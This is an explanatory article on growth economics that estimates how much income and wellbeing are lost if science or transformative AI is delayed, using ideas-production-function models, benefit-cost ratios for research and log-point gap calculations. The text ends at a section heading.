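# The economic cost of delaying transformative AI in growth models where science drives income

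## How does science raise income in a growth model, and what counts as a delay?

The economic cost of delaying transformative AI is the income, and the wellbeing it brings, that people lose because very capable AI reaches the economy later than it could have. Economists estimate such costs with growth models, which are small sets of equations that trace income per person (yearly output divided by population) from year to year. In one large family of these models, income rises over the long run because researchers make discoveries. A delay can cause two kinds of loss. If research stops, people lose the ordinary growth it would have produced (the standard output loss). If the delay postpones a period of much faster growth, people also lose the difference between fast and ordinary growth for as long as the delay lasts (forgone accelerated growth).

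Transformative AI means AI that can do most work, including research, well enough to raise the whole economy's growth rate several-fold. Economists define it in slightly different ways. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, require growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) of at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts that average at about 1.3 percent a year for the United States since 1950, so the threshold would be roughly 4 to 6.5 percent. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, instead call AI transformative once machines can replace workers closely enough that building more machines drives growth by itself.

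Both definitions concern the economy, so even a very intelligent machine might not meet them. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe work by the economist Ben Jones in which physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption hold back innovation even when intelligence is unlimited.

### Compounding and log points

According to Jones, income per person in the United States has grown by around 2 percent a year for 150 years. Compounded at that rate, income doubles in 35 years and rises about twentyfold in 150.

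Log points make compounding easy to handle. One log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm of income. Log points are nearly the same as percentages for small changes but not for large ones. A doubling of income is 69 log points, and 160 log points is almost a fivefold rise.

Two imaginary economies both start with an income of $20,000 a person. One grows at a steady 2 log points a year. The other doesn't grow in the first year, then grows at the same rate. After the first year, the gap between them is about $400. After 35 years, both incomes have roughly doubled, and so has the gap, to about $800. In log points, the gap stays at 2 for as long as the two growth rates match. A single bad year therefore lowers income in every later year, unless the second economy catches up.

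### The ideas production function

Jones, following Paul Romer, argues that discoveries raise everyone's income because ideas are nonrival, which means that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write their spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person.

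The ideas production function describes how that stock grows:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge, dA/dt is the rate at which new knowledge arrives, and R is research effort, in the simplest case the number of researchers. δ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research. λ measures how much research output rises when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, but if λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as many because some of them duplicate each other's work.

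Phi (φ) measures how existing knowledge affects the difficulty of making new discoveries. When φ is positive, earlier findings make researchers more productive, as the microscope did for biologists. When it is negative, the easy discoveries have already been made and each new one takes more work. Jones often writes the equation without delta and with β in place of 1 − φ, but the substance is the same.

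Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, δ × R^λ × A^(φ−1). The exponent on A determines how the economy behaves.

If phi equals 1, A drops out of the growth-rate equation. A fixed number of researchers then produces the same percentage growth for ever, and a permanent increase in research raises growth permanently. Economists call this fully endogenous growth. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) adds a term for AI to an equation of this kind and finds that more effective AI raises the long-run growth rate when phi is 1.

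If phi is below 1, growth is semi-endogenous, and constant research effort no longer sustains a constant growth rate. If research effort is fixed, phi is −2 and knowledge starts out growing at 1 percent a year, the equation implies that growth falls to 0.5 percent after 33 years. After a century, the stock of knowledge is 1.6 times its original size, compared with 2.7 times if growth had stayed at 1 percent. Knowledge can grow at a constant rate only if research effort keeps growing, and that rate is λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of research effort. This holds even when phi is 0.5, where old discoveries help with new ones but too weakly to sustain the growth rate.

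The evidence favours a phi below 1. Jones summarises work with Bloom, Van Reenen and Webb that compares research effort with its results. American productivity growth has been flat or falling since the 1930s while the number of researchers has multiplied. The density of computer chips grew by a steady 35 percent or so a year, but each doubling in recent years took 18 times the research effort it took in the early 1970s. These comparisons imply a phi of about 0.8 for chips, −5 or −6 for corn and soybeans, and −2 for the economy.

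The last figure is uncertain because it assumes that λ is 1. As Trammell and Korinek point out, we can estimate the ratio λ/(1 − φ) from the data, at about one third, but not λ and φ separately. If λ were 0.5, the same ratio would imply that φ is −0.5.

A semi-endogenous model also distinguishes the level of income from its growth rate. A permanent rise in the share of people doing research speeds up growth for a time and leaves income permanently higher, but long-run growth returns to the rate set by population growth. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) makes the same distinction in a model with saving and capital. It also finds that when existing knowledge hinders discovery strongly enough, the steady growth path becomes unstable and innovation fluctuates.

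Growth can take a long time to return to its long-run rate. Jones calculates that with a phi of −2, growth that starts at 2 percent takes about 14 years to fall halfway back to a long-run rate of 1 percent. With the phi for chips, it takes about 200 years.

Any estimate of what a delay costs needs a baseline growth rate, the rate that would prevail without transformative AI. Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of America's 2 percent growth to population growth. Most of the rest came from more schooling, more women in paid work, better use of talent and a rising share of researchers, each of which can rise only so far. A baseline of 2 percent for the next century may therefore be too high.

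### When research effort grows with output

So far the supply of people has limited R. If machines can do research, R depends on how many machines the economy can afford. More knowledge raises output, higher output pays for more machines, and those machines produce more knowledge.

Trammell and Korinek model this by letting research effort grow in proportion to output, which changes the exponent on A in the growth rate from φ − 1 to λ + φ − 1. If λ is larger than 1 − φ, the exponent is positive and growth accelerates as knowledge accumulates. If the two are equal, growth is steady even with a constant population. If λ is smaller, growth still fades unless the population grows. The ratio of λ to 1 − φ estimated for human research is one third, below the threshold of one, so automating research alone would not make growth accelerate indefinitely. It would still raise the long-run growth rate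 by half and could bring a period of faster growth while research spending rises rapidly.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to many fields of research. Progress in one field can then raise productivity in another, in addition to raising output and therefore research budgets. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

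Not every economist accepts that a shortage of researchers is what holds growth back. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* explains that, on the semi-endogenous account, automation relieves this main bottleneck, so growth speeds up dramatically. Trammell and Korinek describe two rival accounts. In one, experiments must be done in sequence, so growth has a maximum rate however many researchers there are. In the other, inventors profit only until somebody overtakes them, and faster invention would shrink those profits until nobody paid for research. If either account is right, automating research raises growth less, and a delay costs less.

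### Putting a value on lost income

A lower income path is a long series of yearly losses, some of them decades away. Present value adds these losses into one number, giving less weight to later years, and the discount rate sets how much less. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post from a philanthropic funder, applies a rate of 4 percent to income. At that rate, $100 lost in 35 years counts as about $25 today.

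The time discount rate, rho, applies to wellbeing rather than money. Most people get less out of an extra dollar as they grow richer, which is a separate reason to count future dollars for less in a growing economy. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, sees little ethical reason to weigh future people's wellbeing less than that of people alive now. Clancy discounts it because each year there is some chance that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help us predict the future.

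Explosive growth from AI is one of the changes on Clancy's list. The baseline model assumes that pausing science affects neither the chance of such a change nor how well people live after it. The model therefore counts the standard loss of output from a pause but leaves out any loss from missing faster growth.

A utility function converts income into wellbeing. Clancy's is

u = 2 + ln(y/y0)

for each year that a person lives in good health, where y is income in that year and y0 is income today. A healthy year at today's income is worth 2 units. Doubling income adds 0.69 units, about a third of the value of the year itself. A 1 percent rise adds about 0.01, so giving 200 people 1 percent more income for a year is worth as much as one extra healthy year of life. The logarithm means that equal percentage gains count equally: an extra $10 for somebody who lives on $1,000 is worth as much as an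 extra $1,000 for somebody on $100,000.

The number 2 is a moral convention that Clancy takes from the funder Open Philanthropy. Clancy concedes that the formula has the awkward effect of making a richer person's life more valuable to save. Economists can also use a curvature parameter, gamma, to make the value of extra income fall faster or more slowly than it does with the logarithm. A gamma of 1 gives the logarithm.

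### Four things called a delay

People use "delay" for at least four different events, and the losses differ.

| What stops or slows | What carries on | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|
| All research | Production with existing knowledge | Standard output loss, plus forgone accelerated growth if transformative AI comes later as a result |
| Development of stronger AI | Other research, and use of existing AI | Forgone accelerated growth |
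| Use of AI across the economy | AI development and other research | Part of the accelerated growth, for as long as the restraint lasts |
| Adoption in one group of countries | Growth at the frontier | Forgone accelerated growth in those countries |

The science pause is a thought experiment in which all research stops. In Clancy's version, the pause lasts one year, and income growth dips only much later because discoveries take time to become products and spread, an interval called the diffusion lag. Growth stays above zero even in the year of the dip because some of it does not depend on new science.

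Stopping only the development of stronger AI is closer to what people propose in practice. If this delays the start of AI-driven growth by D years, ordinary growth continues during those years. *The AI Dilemma*, a forum post that extends a model by Jones of the choice between growth and the risk of extinction, includes growth outside AI and finds that it weakens the case for accepting high risks. Under the stop to frontier training in *How much benefit does a pause pace cost us*, people could still fine-tune existing models, improve the software around them and reorganise companies to use them. The post leaves open how much of AI's benefit would remain.

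A pause on AI could become hard to distinguish from a pause on science. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that once AI drives nearly all growth, halting it would amount to halting technology, much as a pause on electricity in 1880 would have held up most other inventions. Whether this holds depends on how much of research AI has already taken over when the pause begins. In scenarios for 2026 to 2030 from the AI company Anthropic, faster discovery of ideas adds relatively little to growth, so pausing AI in those years would still be very different from pausing science.

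Governments might instead allow AI development to continue but restrict its use. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that slower automation can bring workers significant gains, but the economy forgoes a growing fraction of its output. The research organisation RAND compares a world that limits AI to tools with one that accepts autonomous agents. In its simulations, the second economy grows 3.8 percentage points faster a year on average and is nearly four times larger than the first by 2045. A steady gap of 3.8 points over twenty years would make it only 2.1 times larger, so a minority of simulations with very fast growth presumably accounts for part of the fourfold difference.

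When some countries adopt AI later than others, the late adopters lose income. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) compares two paths for the same poorer economy, one that receives the AI boost at once and one that receives it ten years later. Ordinary growth is the same on both paths, so it does not affect the income gap between them. In the central case, which assumes full automation and frontier growth of 18 percent a year, the gap reaches 160 log points, which means income is almost five times as high on the path without the delay.

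Low wages are one reason to expect a lag in poorer countries. In a stylised example from Coefficient Giving, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker paid $65,000 in Seattle, but loses money if it replaces one paid $2,000 in Lilongwe. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) gives a more optimistic estimate, that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 percent of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7 percent in rich ones, and that small, cheap tools would be enough. But those tools help people in their existing jobs, while the fivefold gap comes from machines that take over nearly all work, including physical work.

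For each of these delays the question is the same: how much lower is the path of income, and how much does that matter?

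## What does one lost year of ordinary science cost?

Economists who estimate the value of a year of research have mostly wanted to know whether research is worth its cost, so they tend to report a return per dollar of research spending. These estimates rest on comparing a world with a given year of research to a world without it, which is also the comparison needed to estimate the cost of a pause in science.

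### A year without innovation

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, give the simplest version of this calculation. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones who estimated phi.) They imagine a country that stops all investment in innovation for one year, then carries out the same projects it would have otherwise, each a year late. The economy then reaches every level of productivity a year late too, so income is lower by one year's growth, g, in every later year. It is a strong assumption that this gap never closes.

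A loss of g in every future year has a present value of g/r, where r is the discount rate on income. On the other side is the money the country would have spent on innovation that year, x, as a share of income, y. The ratio of benefit to cost is

(g/r) / (x/y)

For the United States, Jones and Summers put growth at 1.8 percent, the discount rate at 5 percent, and research and development (R&D) at 2.7 percent of GDP. Dividing 0.018 by 0.05 gives 0.36, and dividing that by 0.027 gives 13.3. On average, a dollar of R&D brings the economy $13.30 in present value.

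A year without innovation costs the country a little over half a year's income. The loss is 1.8 percent of income each year, a sum that grows as income does. The full loss is g/(r − g) of one year's income, according to the proof behind the formula. That is 0.018/0.032, or 56 percent, though Jones and Summers don't print this figure. The R&D money saved, counted in the same way, comes to about 4 percent of a year's income.

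The ratio depends heavily on the discount rate. It is 6.7 at a rate of 10 percent and 33.3 at 2 percent. Jones and Summers also list 66.7 for 1 percent, but that figure means little because the sums behind the formula are infinite when r is below g.

The baseline assumes that research yields returns immediately. For a delay of D years, Jones and Summers multiply the ratio by e^(−(r−g)D). They assume typical delays of three years for product development, six for applied research and 20 for basic research. The spending-weighted average is 6.5 years, which lowers the ratio from 13.3 to 9.6. If all research took 20 years to yield returns, the ratio would be 4.9. However, these figures mix two discount rates. The baseline ratio uses an r of 5 percent, while the delay adjustment uses 6.8 percent. With a 20-year delay, the ratio would be 7.0 using 5 percent throughout, or 3.6 using 6.8 percent.

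Capital also lowers the ratio, because some of each year's growth comes from additional machines and buildings. If new ideas raise output by themselves, and firms then buy more equipment because it has become worth buying, innovation directly accounts for two thirds of growth and the ratio is 8.9. But many ideas, such as a better microchip design, are useless until somebody builds them into equipment. The calculation should then include the cost of that equipment, because the country in the thought experiment loses just as much output as before but also saves what it would have spent on the machines. Adding private net investment, at 4.0 percent of GDP, lowers the ratio to 5.3, and adding all the investment that raises capital per worker lowers it to 4.0.

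Counting health gains raises the estimated return, because GDP leaves out most of the value of a longer life. If the value of being alive makes up 25 percent of a broader measure of income and grows by 1 percent a year, Jones and Summers find that the benefit-cost ratio rises from 13.3 to 15.8. If it makes up half and grows by 2.5 percent a year, the ratio rises to 31.9. They call these figures especially speculative. They cautiously estimate an overall benefit of about $5 for each dollar spent, and they find it hard to get an estimate below $4.

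### From all innovation to science alone

In that calculation, a pause eliminates the whole 1.8 percent of growth because all company and university laboratories close. Clancy estimates the cost of a narrower pause, in which only science stops and companies keep developing products from existing knowledge. Clancy measures science by spending on basic research, which is about $357 billion a year worldwide, or 15.5 percent of all R&D.

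Scientific and technological progress raises income by 1 percent a year in this model (G = 1 percent). Other sources add about another 1 percent, but they are the same with or without the pause, so they don't affect the comparison. When the effects of the pause arrive, growth from progress falls to 0.75 percent for one year and then returns to 1 percent. Income in every later year is 0.25 percent lower than it would have been without the pause.

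The pause therefore removes about a quarter of one year's technological progress. Clancy estimates the share at 24 percent, based on two findings. In 2018 about 26 percent of patents cited a scientific article directly, and R&D managers surveyed in 1994 estimated that about 20 percent of their projects depended on public research. Patents that rely on science are worth about a quarter more than others, so they account for about 30 percent of the value of technological progress.

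Many other patents are linked to science indirectly, for example by citing an earlier patent that cites science. With these included, 61 percent of patents from 1975 to 2015 trace back to a scientific article. The data omit links that run through patents from before 1975, and Clancy assumes the true figure is about 75 percent.

The last step is a judgement that engineers with no new science to draw on would keep improving existing technology, so progress would slow but not stop.

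| Link to science | Share of the value of progress | Slowdown in the pause | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Indirect | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| None | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| All inventions | 100% | | 25% |

Nobody has measured the slowdowns of 50 and 20 percent, and Clancy admits that the 50 is a bit arbitrary. If both were twice as large, the loss of income would double. An older study by the economist James Adams suggests larger slowdowns, since it credited science with at least 57 percent of productivity growth in American manufacturing between 1953 and 1966. Clancy gives this study little weight because its data and methods are old. The true share could also be below a quarter, because a citation doesn't prove that an invention needed the article it cites.

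### The 74-year lag

Clancy assumes that 74 years pass between a year of science and its effect on the average person in the world. Science takes the first 20 of those years to become technology in a rich country. The interval between changes in research funding and changes in productivity supports the 20-year figure, as does the age of the articles that patents cite.

The other 54 years are the time technology takes to spread around the world, the midpoint between 60 years for income and 48 for health. For income, Clancy asks how long the world average, growing at 2.2 percent a year, would take to reach a leading country's current level. In 2019 average income was $16,552 in the world and $63,393 in the United States, a gap of 62 years. Germany and Britain are closer to the world average, at around 50 years. For health, Clancy looks for the year in which a rich country had the world's current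 life expectancy. That was 72.8 years in 2019, a level Americans had reached by 1976.

These comparisons treat the whole income gap between countries as a delay in receiving technology. Poor government or a shortage of capital can also keep people poor long after a technology has reached them, so 54 years may be too long. In a separate study, Comin and Mestieri followed particular technologies from country to country and found an average adoption lag of 44 years.

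### The chance that the old trends stop

Clancy uses the current "epistemic regime" to mean the period in which past trends are still a guide to the future, and gives it a 2 percent chance of ending in any year. Transformative AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of that, which amounts to a 27.5 percent chance that it arrives by 2043. A major break in economic trends accounts for another 0.3 points, and human extinction from causes other than AI for 0.08.

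If the regime has a 2 percent chance of ending each year, it has a 22 percent chance of lasting 74 years. In the other 78 percent of cases, it ends before the lost growth would have appeared, and the model counts no loss.

The 2 percent figure is a rough choice. Answers in a large forecasting tournament imply a yearly chance of only 0.05 to 0.7 percent. Clancy thinks that range is too low, partly because the tournament asked about only a few of the ways the world could change.

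### What the lost year comes to

Clancy reports results as multiples of a benchmark, which is the good done by giving one dollar to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. The income part of the simple model is short enough to rebuild:

1. Today's population is 8.05 billion. With growth of 0.6 percent a year and a 2 percent yearly chance of leaving the regime, the expected number of people still inside it after 74 years is 2.8 billion.
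2. For each of them, the model expects about 70 further years of life inside the regime, including the lives of their descendants.
3. In each of those years income is 0.25 percent lower, which costs 0.0025 units of wellbeing (a healthy year at today's income is worth 2 units).
4. The product is about 490 million units. Handing out $24.5 trillion, one dollar at a time, to people on $50,000 a year would do the same amount of good.
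5. Dividing by the $357 billion that the world spends on science gives 68 times the benchmark.

Health adds more to the cost than income does. Clancy attributes 56 percent of the yearly fall in death rates to science. Half of the fall comes directly from science, and the other half comes from economic growth, an eighth of which comes from science.

In the simple model, a pause has the odd effect of slowing population growth for as long as the regime lasts. Birth and death rates both fall on a steady schedule, and without a pause the population grows by 0.6 percent a year. After a pause, death rates stay slightly behind schedule but birth rates don't, so the population grows by 0.5967 percent a year instead. The difference compounds, so over a few centuries the pause prevents a large number of births.

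Clancy therefore built a more realistic version. Survival rates follow American life tables, and medical progress slows as lifespans approach 120. A one-year pause sets health back by about seven months. The pause can shorten lives, but it doesn't change the number of births, which is fixed at 130 million a year.

| Multiples of the benchmark | Income | Health | Both together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
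| Simple model | 68 | 175 | 88 | 331 |
| Realistic health | 39 | 25 | 5 | 69 |

The "both together" column is included because an extra year of life is worth more to people who have grown richer. Most of the drop from 331 to 69 comes from health, but the income part falls too, since fewer people are alive in the distant future to feel the loss. Clancy prefers the lower total, mainly because it fits population forecasts better and depends less on distant centuries. It may be somewhat too low for anyone who thinks the number of people born matters in itself. Multiplying 69 by the world's spending on science gives about $25 trillion, again in dollars given to people who earn $50,000.

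Both totals assume that science creates no new dangers. Much of Clancy's work concerns engineered pandemics that future biology might make possible. Leaving aside any risk of extinction, experienced forecasters' median estimates of the pandemic risk lower the 69 only to 68, and biosecurity experts' lower it to 48.

### A trillion dollars for a tenth of a point

Clancy's *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (April 2026) gives a much simpler calculation for the United States. Suppose income per person grows by 2.1 percent in one year instead of 2 percent, then returns to 2 percent growth. On an income of $90,000, the extra 0.1 percent is $90 a year. The average American is about 40 and might work for another 25 years, so the total gain for 340 million people is $765 billion.

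Faster progress would also improve health. American life expectancy has been rising by about 0.1 years each year, so five percent more progress would add 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. The US health department's lowest value for a year of life is $282,000, which makes the gain worth $1,410 a person and $479 billion for the country. The two gains together are worth about $1.2 trillion. The department's highest value, $1.5 million, would raise the total to about $3.3 trillion.

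Clancy notes that the sum takes shortcuts. It leaves out population change, discounting and people not yet born, and it holds the gain at $90 a year even though incomes grow. An online calculator without these shortcuts gives the same $1.2 trillion under its default settings. According to Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), the calculator tracks incomes for 300 years and measures a gain by the amount of cash today that would make people equally well off.

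These figures for a small gain can be scaled up to a lost year. Losing the full 2 percent would cost 20 times as much, about $25 trillion. Of that, $15 trillion is lost income, which is half of a year's American GDP and close to the 56 percent from Jones and Summers's formula. If the lost year reduced income by only 0.25 percent, as in the model of a science pause, the income loss would be $1.9 trillion.

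Even that figure is too high for a science pause, because the shortcut is for a pause in growth and ignores the time science takes to produce growth. With a lag of 20 years, the average American would have only five working years left when the pause began to affect growth.

### Is the last research project worth as much as the average one?

A complete pause stops good and bad projects alike, so the average return to research measures its cost. Most slowdowns are partial, and their cost depends on the marginal return, which is what society loses when research shrinks by a small amount. Clancy assumes that the two returns are about the same.

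Davidson (2022), in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, directly estimates the marginal return to all R&D rather than to science. He starts with a toy example in which the world spends $2 trillion a year on R&D, which raises productivity by 1 percent a year. Spending another $20 billion, or 1 percent more, raises that year's growth to 1.01 percent and makes 8 billion people 0.01 percent richer. Over 50 years, this does as much good as raising the incomes of 400 million people by 10 percent for one year, which is 100 times the benchmark.

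Davidson then makes the example more realistic. R&D gets credit for only 40 percent of productivity growth, since new businesses and learning on the job also contribute. Davidson multiplies the result by 0.7 because some people may never benefit from progress in rich countries, and by 1.5 because higher productivity also leads to more machines. The remaining changes, which roughly cancel out, include a longer time horizon, which raises the return, and a gain that fades as ideas get harder to find, which lowers it. The final estimate is 45 times the benchmark.

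That is close to the 39 for income in Clancy's realistic model, but the match is partly a coincidence. Davidson assumes no lag, a time discount rate of only 0.2 percent and a gain that fades, while Clancy assumes a long lag, a 2 percent chance of exit and a gain that lasts.

The marginal return is lower partly because researchers duplicate each other's work, which λ captures in the ideas production function. Davidson sets λ at 0.75, so cutting research by 1 percent reduces the year's discoveries by 0.75 percent. Cutting it in half reduces them by 41 percent, and only a complete stop eliminates them all. A partial slowdown therefore reduces discoveries by a smaller percentage than it reduces research spending.

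The difficulty of finding new ideas also matters. When easy ideas run out, extra research today partly uses up discoveries that somebody would have made later. Jones and Summers combine this with duplication in one formula. Written with λ and φ, the marginal return is the average return multiplied by

λ / (1 + (λ − φ) × g/r)

The multiplier is 1 when λ and φ are both 1. Jones and Summers try values that give multipliers from 0.28 to 0.86, so the last dollar of R&D returns between $3.70 and $11.40, compared with $13.30 for the average dollar. They don't try a φ as low as −2, which is Charles Jones's estimate for the whole economy when λ is 1. Those values give a multiplier of 0.48 and a return of $6.40.

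Jones and Summers also give reasons to think the gap is small. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which projects will succeed. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for start-ups barely predicted how the investments turned out. If funders can't identify the best projects, the ones they would cut first may be as good as the rest. Evidence from medical research also supports high marginal returns. An extra $10 million from the US National Institutes of Health led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, about half of them for diseases the money wasn't meant for.

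The argument from uncertainty has limits. If funders have even a little skill at judging projects, they will cut the weaker ones first, and a small slowdown will cost less than an estimate based on the average.

Clancy acknowledges in a footnote that the 25 percent share is closer to a marginal value than to an average one. In a short pause, engineers can turn to good ideas they had set aside, but those ideas would run out in a long pause. Clancy expects that ending science for good would slow growth dramatically. Multiplying the cost of a one-year pause by ten would therefore understate the cost of a ten-year pause.

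### Why transformative AI drops out of the sum

For each future year, Clancy's model adds two terms:

(chance that the regime has lasted) × (wellbeing if it has) + (chance that it has ended) × (wellbeing if it has)

A pause changes the first term because it makes income and health worse. The model assumes the second term stays the same, so it cancels when one world is subtracted from the other, however large it is. Even if people were a thousand times richer after transformative AI, the total would still be 69.

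Clancy makes this assumption because academic researchers do most of the world's basic science, while AI progress comes mainly from company laboratories, so a pause in one might have little effect on the other. Clancy also told 80,000 Hours that he doubts very capable AI would make growth explode. But a delay to AI moves the date of the exit by definition, so the second term no longer cancels. If ordinary research continues during the delay, the loss measured by the figure of 69 may hardly occur.

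The value of ordinary science also depends heavily on the yearly chance of exit. If that chance were 5 percent instead of 2, the income return in Clancy's simple model would fall from 68 to about 2, because the regime would almost certainly end before the 74 years passed. So the sooner someone expects transformative AI, the less a lost year of ordinary science costs in this model.

Davidson reaches a similar conclusion without the long lag. If a technology such as AI will speed up research, and today's R&D can't change when that happens, today's R&D is worth less because the faster research would have found most of the same ideas later. If today's R&D makes the speedup happen sooner, its value could be more than 100 times higher. Davidson leaves this second case out of the main estimate, partly because the funder that commissioned the work would rather reduce the risks of such a technology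 than hasten its arrival.

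## What more is lost when the delay postpones faster growth?

In Clancy's model, a pause in science doesn't change when transformative AI arrives, so faster growth cancels out of the calculation. Delaying AI, however, postpones that faster growth. The cost is easiest to see in an economy with only two growth rates. Income per person grows at the baseline rate, g0, until AI takes effect at date A, and at the accelerated rate, g1, from then on.

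### Three paths, year by year

Suppose g0 is 2 log points a year, g1 is 18 (a figure from published scenarios of full automation), and AI takes effect at the end of year 3. The table shows income on three paths, in log points above today's level.

| End of year | No delay | AI one year late | All growth stops in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 6 |
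| 5 | 42 | 26 | 24 |
| 6 | 60 | 44 | 42 |

When only AI is late, no income is lost for the first three years. In year 4 income grows by 2 log points instead of 18, so it falls 16 log points below where it would have been without the delay. After that, income grows by 18 log points a year with or without the delay, so the gap stays at 16.

When all growth stops in year 1, everything afterwards, including AI, happens a year late. Income immediately falls 2 log points behind and stays there until year 4, when the undelayed economy speeds up while the delayed one still has one more year of slow growth. From then on the gap is 18 log points.

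The last column is the "no delay" column moved down by one row. A complete stop of D years shifts the whole path by D years, so people always have the income they would otherwise have had D years earlier. Once both economies grow at g1, being D years behind means being g1 × D log points poorer. That loss splits into two parts:

g1 × D = g0 × D + (g1 − g0) × D

The standard output loss is g0 × D, where g0 is the ordinary growth rate and D is the length of the delay. If AI would raise the growth rate to g1, the delay also causes a loss of (g1 − g0) × D from forgone faster growth. If ordinary growth continues and only AI is late, only this second loss remains.

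The same result follows from writing out log income, relative to today, at some late date t:

- With no delay, it is g0 × A + g1 × (t − A).
- With AI D years late, it is g0 × (A + D) + g1 × (t − A − D).
- With a complete stop of D years before AI arrives, it is g0 × A + g1 × (t − A − D).

Subtracting either delayed path from the undelayed one cancels both A and t. So in this model the eventual gap is the same whether AI was due in three years or thirty, and whether the gap is measured ten or fifty years after the transition.

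The two parts of the loss add up exactly only in log points. A gap of 16 log points lowers income by 14.8 percent, because e^(−0.16) is 0.852, and the 2 log points from ordinary growth lower it by 2.0 percent. Together they lower income by 16.5 percent, rather than the 16.8 percent they sum to, because the second loss applies to an income that the first has already reduced.

The gap in dollars keeps growing as incomes rise. If income starts at $20,000 and only AI is delayed, the gap is about $5,400 at the end of year 6 and $19,000 at the end of year 13.

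After a one-year AI delay, the economy reaches each later income level about 10.7 months late instead of 12, because ordinary growth during the wait makes up 2 of the 18 log points that would otherwise be lost. A five-year delay would lower income by 80 log points, or 55 percent.

These figures are based on continuous growth rates of 2 and 18 percent, which is how log points work. If the rates are ordinary yearly percentages, a one-year delay leaves income 13.6 percent lower than it would have been (1.02/1.18 ≈ 0.864).

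### A smaller acceleration

The size of the loss depends heavily on g1. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for GDP growth in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. If g1 is 5 percent, a complete one-year stop lowers income by 5 log points, of which 2 are ordinary growth and 3 are forgone acceleration. An AI-only delay loses only the acceleration, so it leaves income about 3 percent lower instead of 14.8 percent.

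The standard loss is also smaller when some ordinary growth continues. On Clancy's figures, a year without science eventually leads to a loss of 0.25 log points, and a year without any scientific or technological progress leads to a loss of 1. The loss is the full 2 only if all growth stops. The table adds each of these losses to the forgone acceleration, assuming AI also comes a year late.

| What stops for a year | Standard output loss | Total with g1 of 18% | Total with g1 of 5% |
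|---|---|---|---|
| Only progress towards transformative AI | 0 | 16 | 3 |
| Science as well | 0.25 | 16.25 | 3.25 |
| All technological progress | 1 | 17 | 4 |
| All growth | 2 | 18 | 5 |

If AI raises growth to 18 percent, the standard loss is at most a ninth of the total, so leaving it out would still give a close estimate. The standard loss can be two fifths of the total if AI raises growth to only 5 percent. The two parts of the loss are equal when g1 is twice g0, here 4 percent, which is the bottom of Moll and Imas's range.

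The totals add losses that arrive at different times. Clancy expects the loss of 0.25 log points to reach the average person 74 years after the pause, while the forgone acceleration begins when AI would have taken effect. The row for science also assumes that a pause in science delays AI. If it didn't, the loss would be only the 0.25 log points.

### When growth speeds up gradually

Growth would take time to rise from 2 to 18 percent, and Latham-Proença derives the gap for a gradual acceleration. The derivation concerns poorer countries that adopt AI late, but the algebra is the same if AI comes late everywhere.

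Let b(t) be the growth boost, meaning growth with AI minus ordinary growth, t years after AI begins to raise growth on the undelayed path. The undelayed economy grows at g0 + b(t). The delayed one receives the same boost D years later, so it grows at g0 + b(t − D). Subtracting one growth rate from the other and adding up the differences over time gives

ln(income without delay / income with delay) = ∫ b(s) ds, from s = t − D to s = t

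The gap is therefore the extra growth the undelayed economy has had in the past D years. Earlier extra growth doesn't count because the delayed economy has since had it too. If ordinary growth also stopped for D years, the gap is larger by g0 × D, as before.

In Latham-Proença's central case, growth in the leading economies rises from 2 to 18 percent over 15 years, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Applying the formula to that curve with a delay of one year gives these gaps, which Latham-Proença does not print:

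| Years since AI began to raise growth on the undelayed path | Gap in log points |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 9.3 |
| 12 | 12.6 |
| 15 | 15.7 |
| 16 and later | 16 |

The gap changes each year by b(t) − b(t − D). While growth is speeding up, the undelayed economy is D years further along the curve, so it grows faster and the gap widens. It reaches its maximum growth rate in year 15. With a one-year delay, the delayed economy reaches the same rate in year 16, and the gap stops widening. With a 10-year delay, the gap would keep widening until year 25.

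The final gap is the same 16 log points as in the model with a sudden jump, but it takes about a decade for most of it to appear. Five years into the transition, a one-year delay has lowered income by less than losing one year of ordinary growth would. The early effect could be even smaller. In the modest scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, so if that boost came a year late, income in 2030 would be less than half a percent lower.

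The gap between the delayed economy and the one without a delay stays constant only if the growth rate does. Latham-Proença points out that the gap closes if the boost is temporary, because the delayed economy is still growing faster after the other has slowed down. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening.

### Does a one-year stop make AI a year late?

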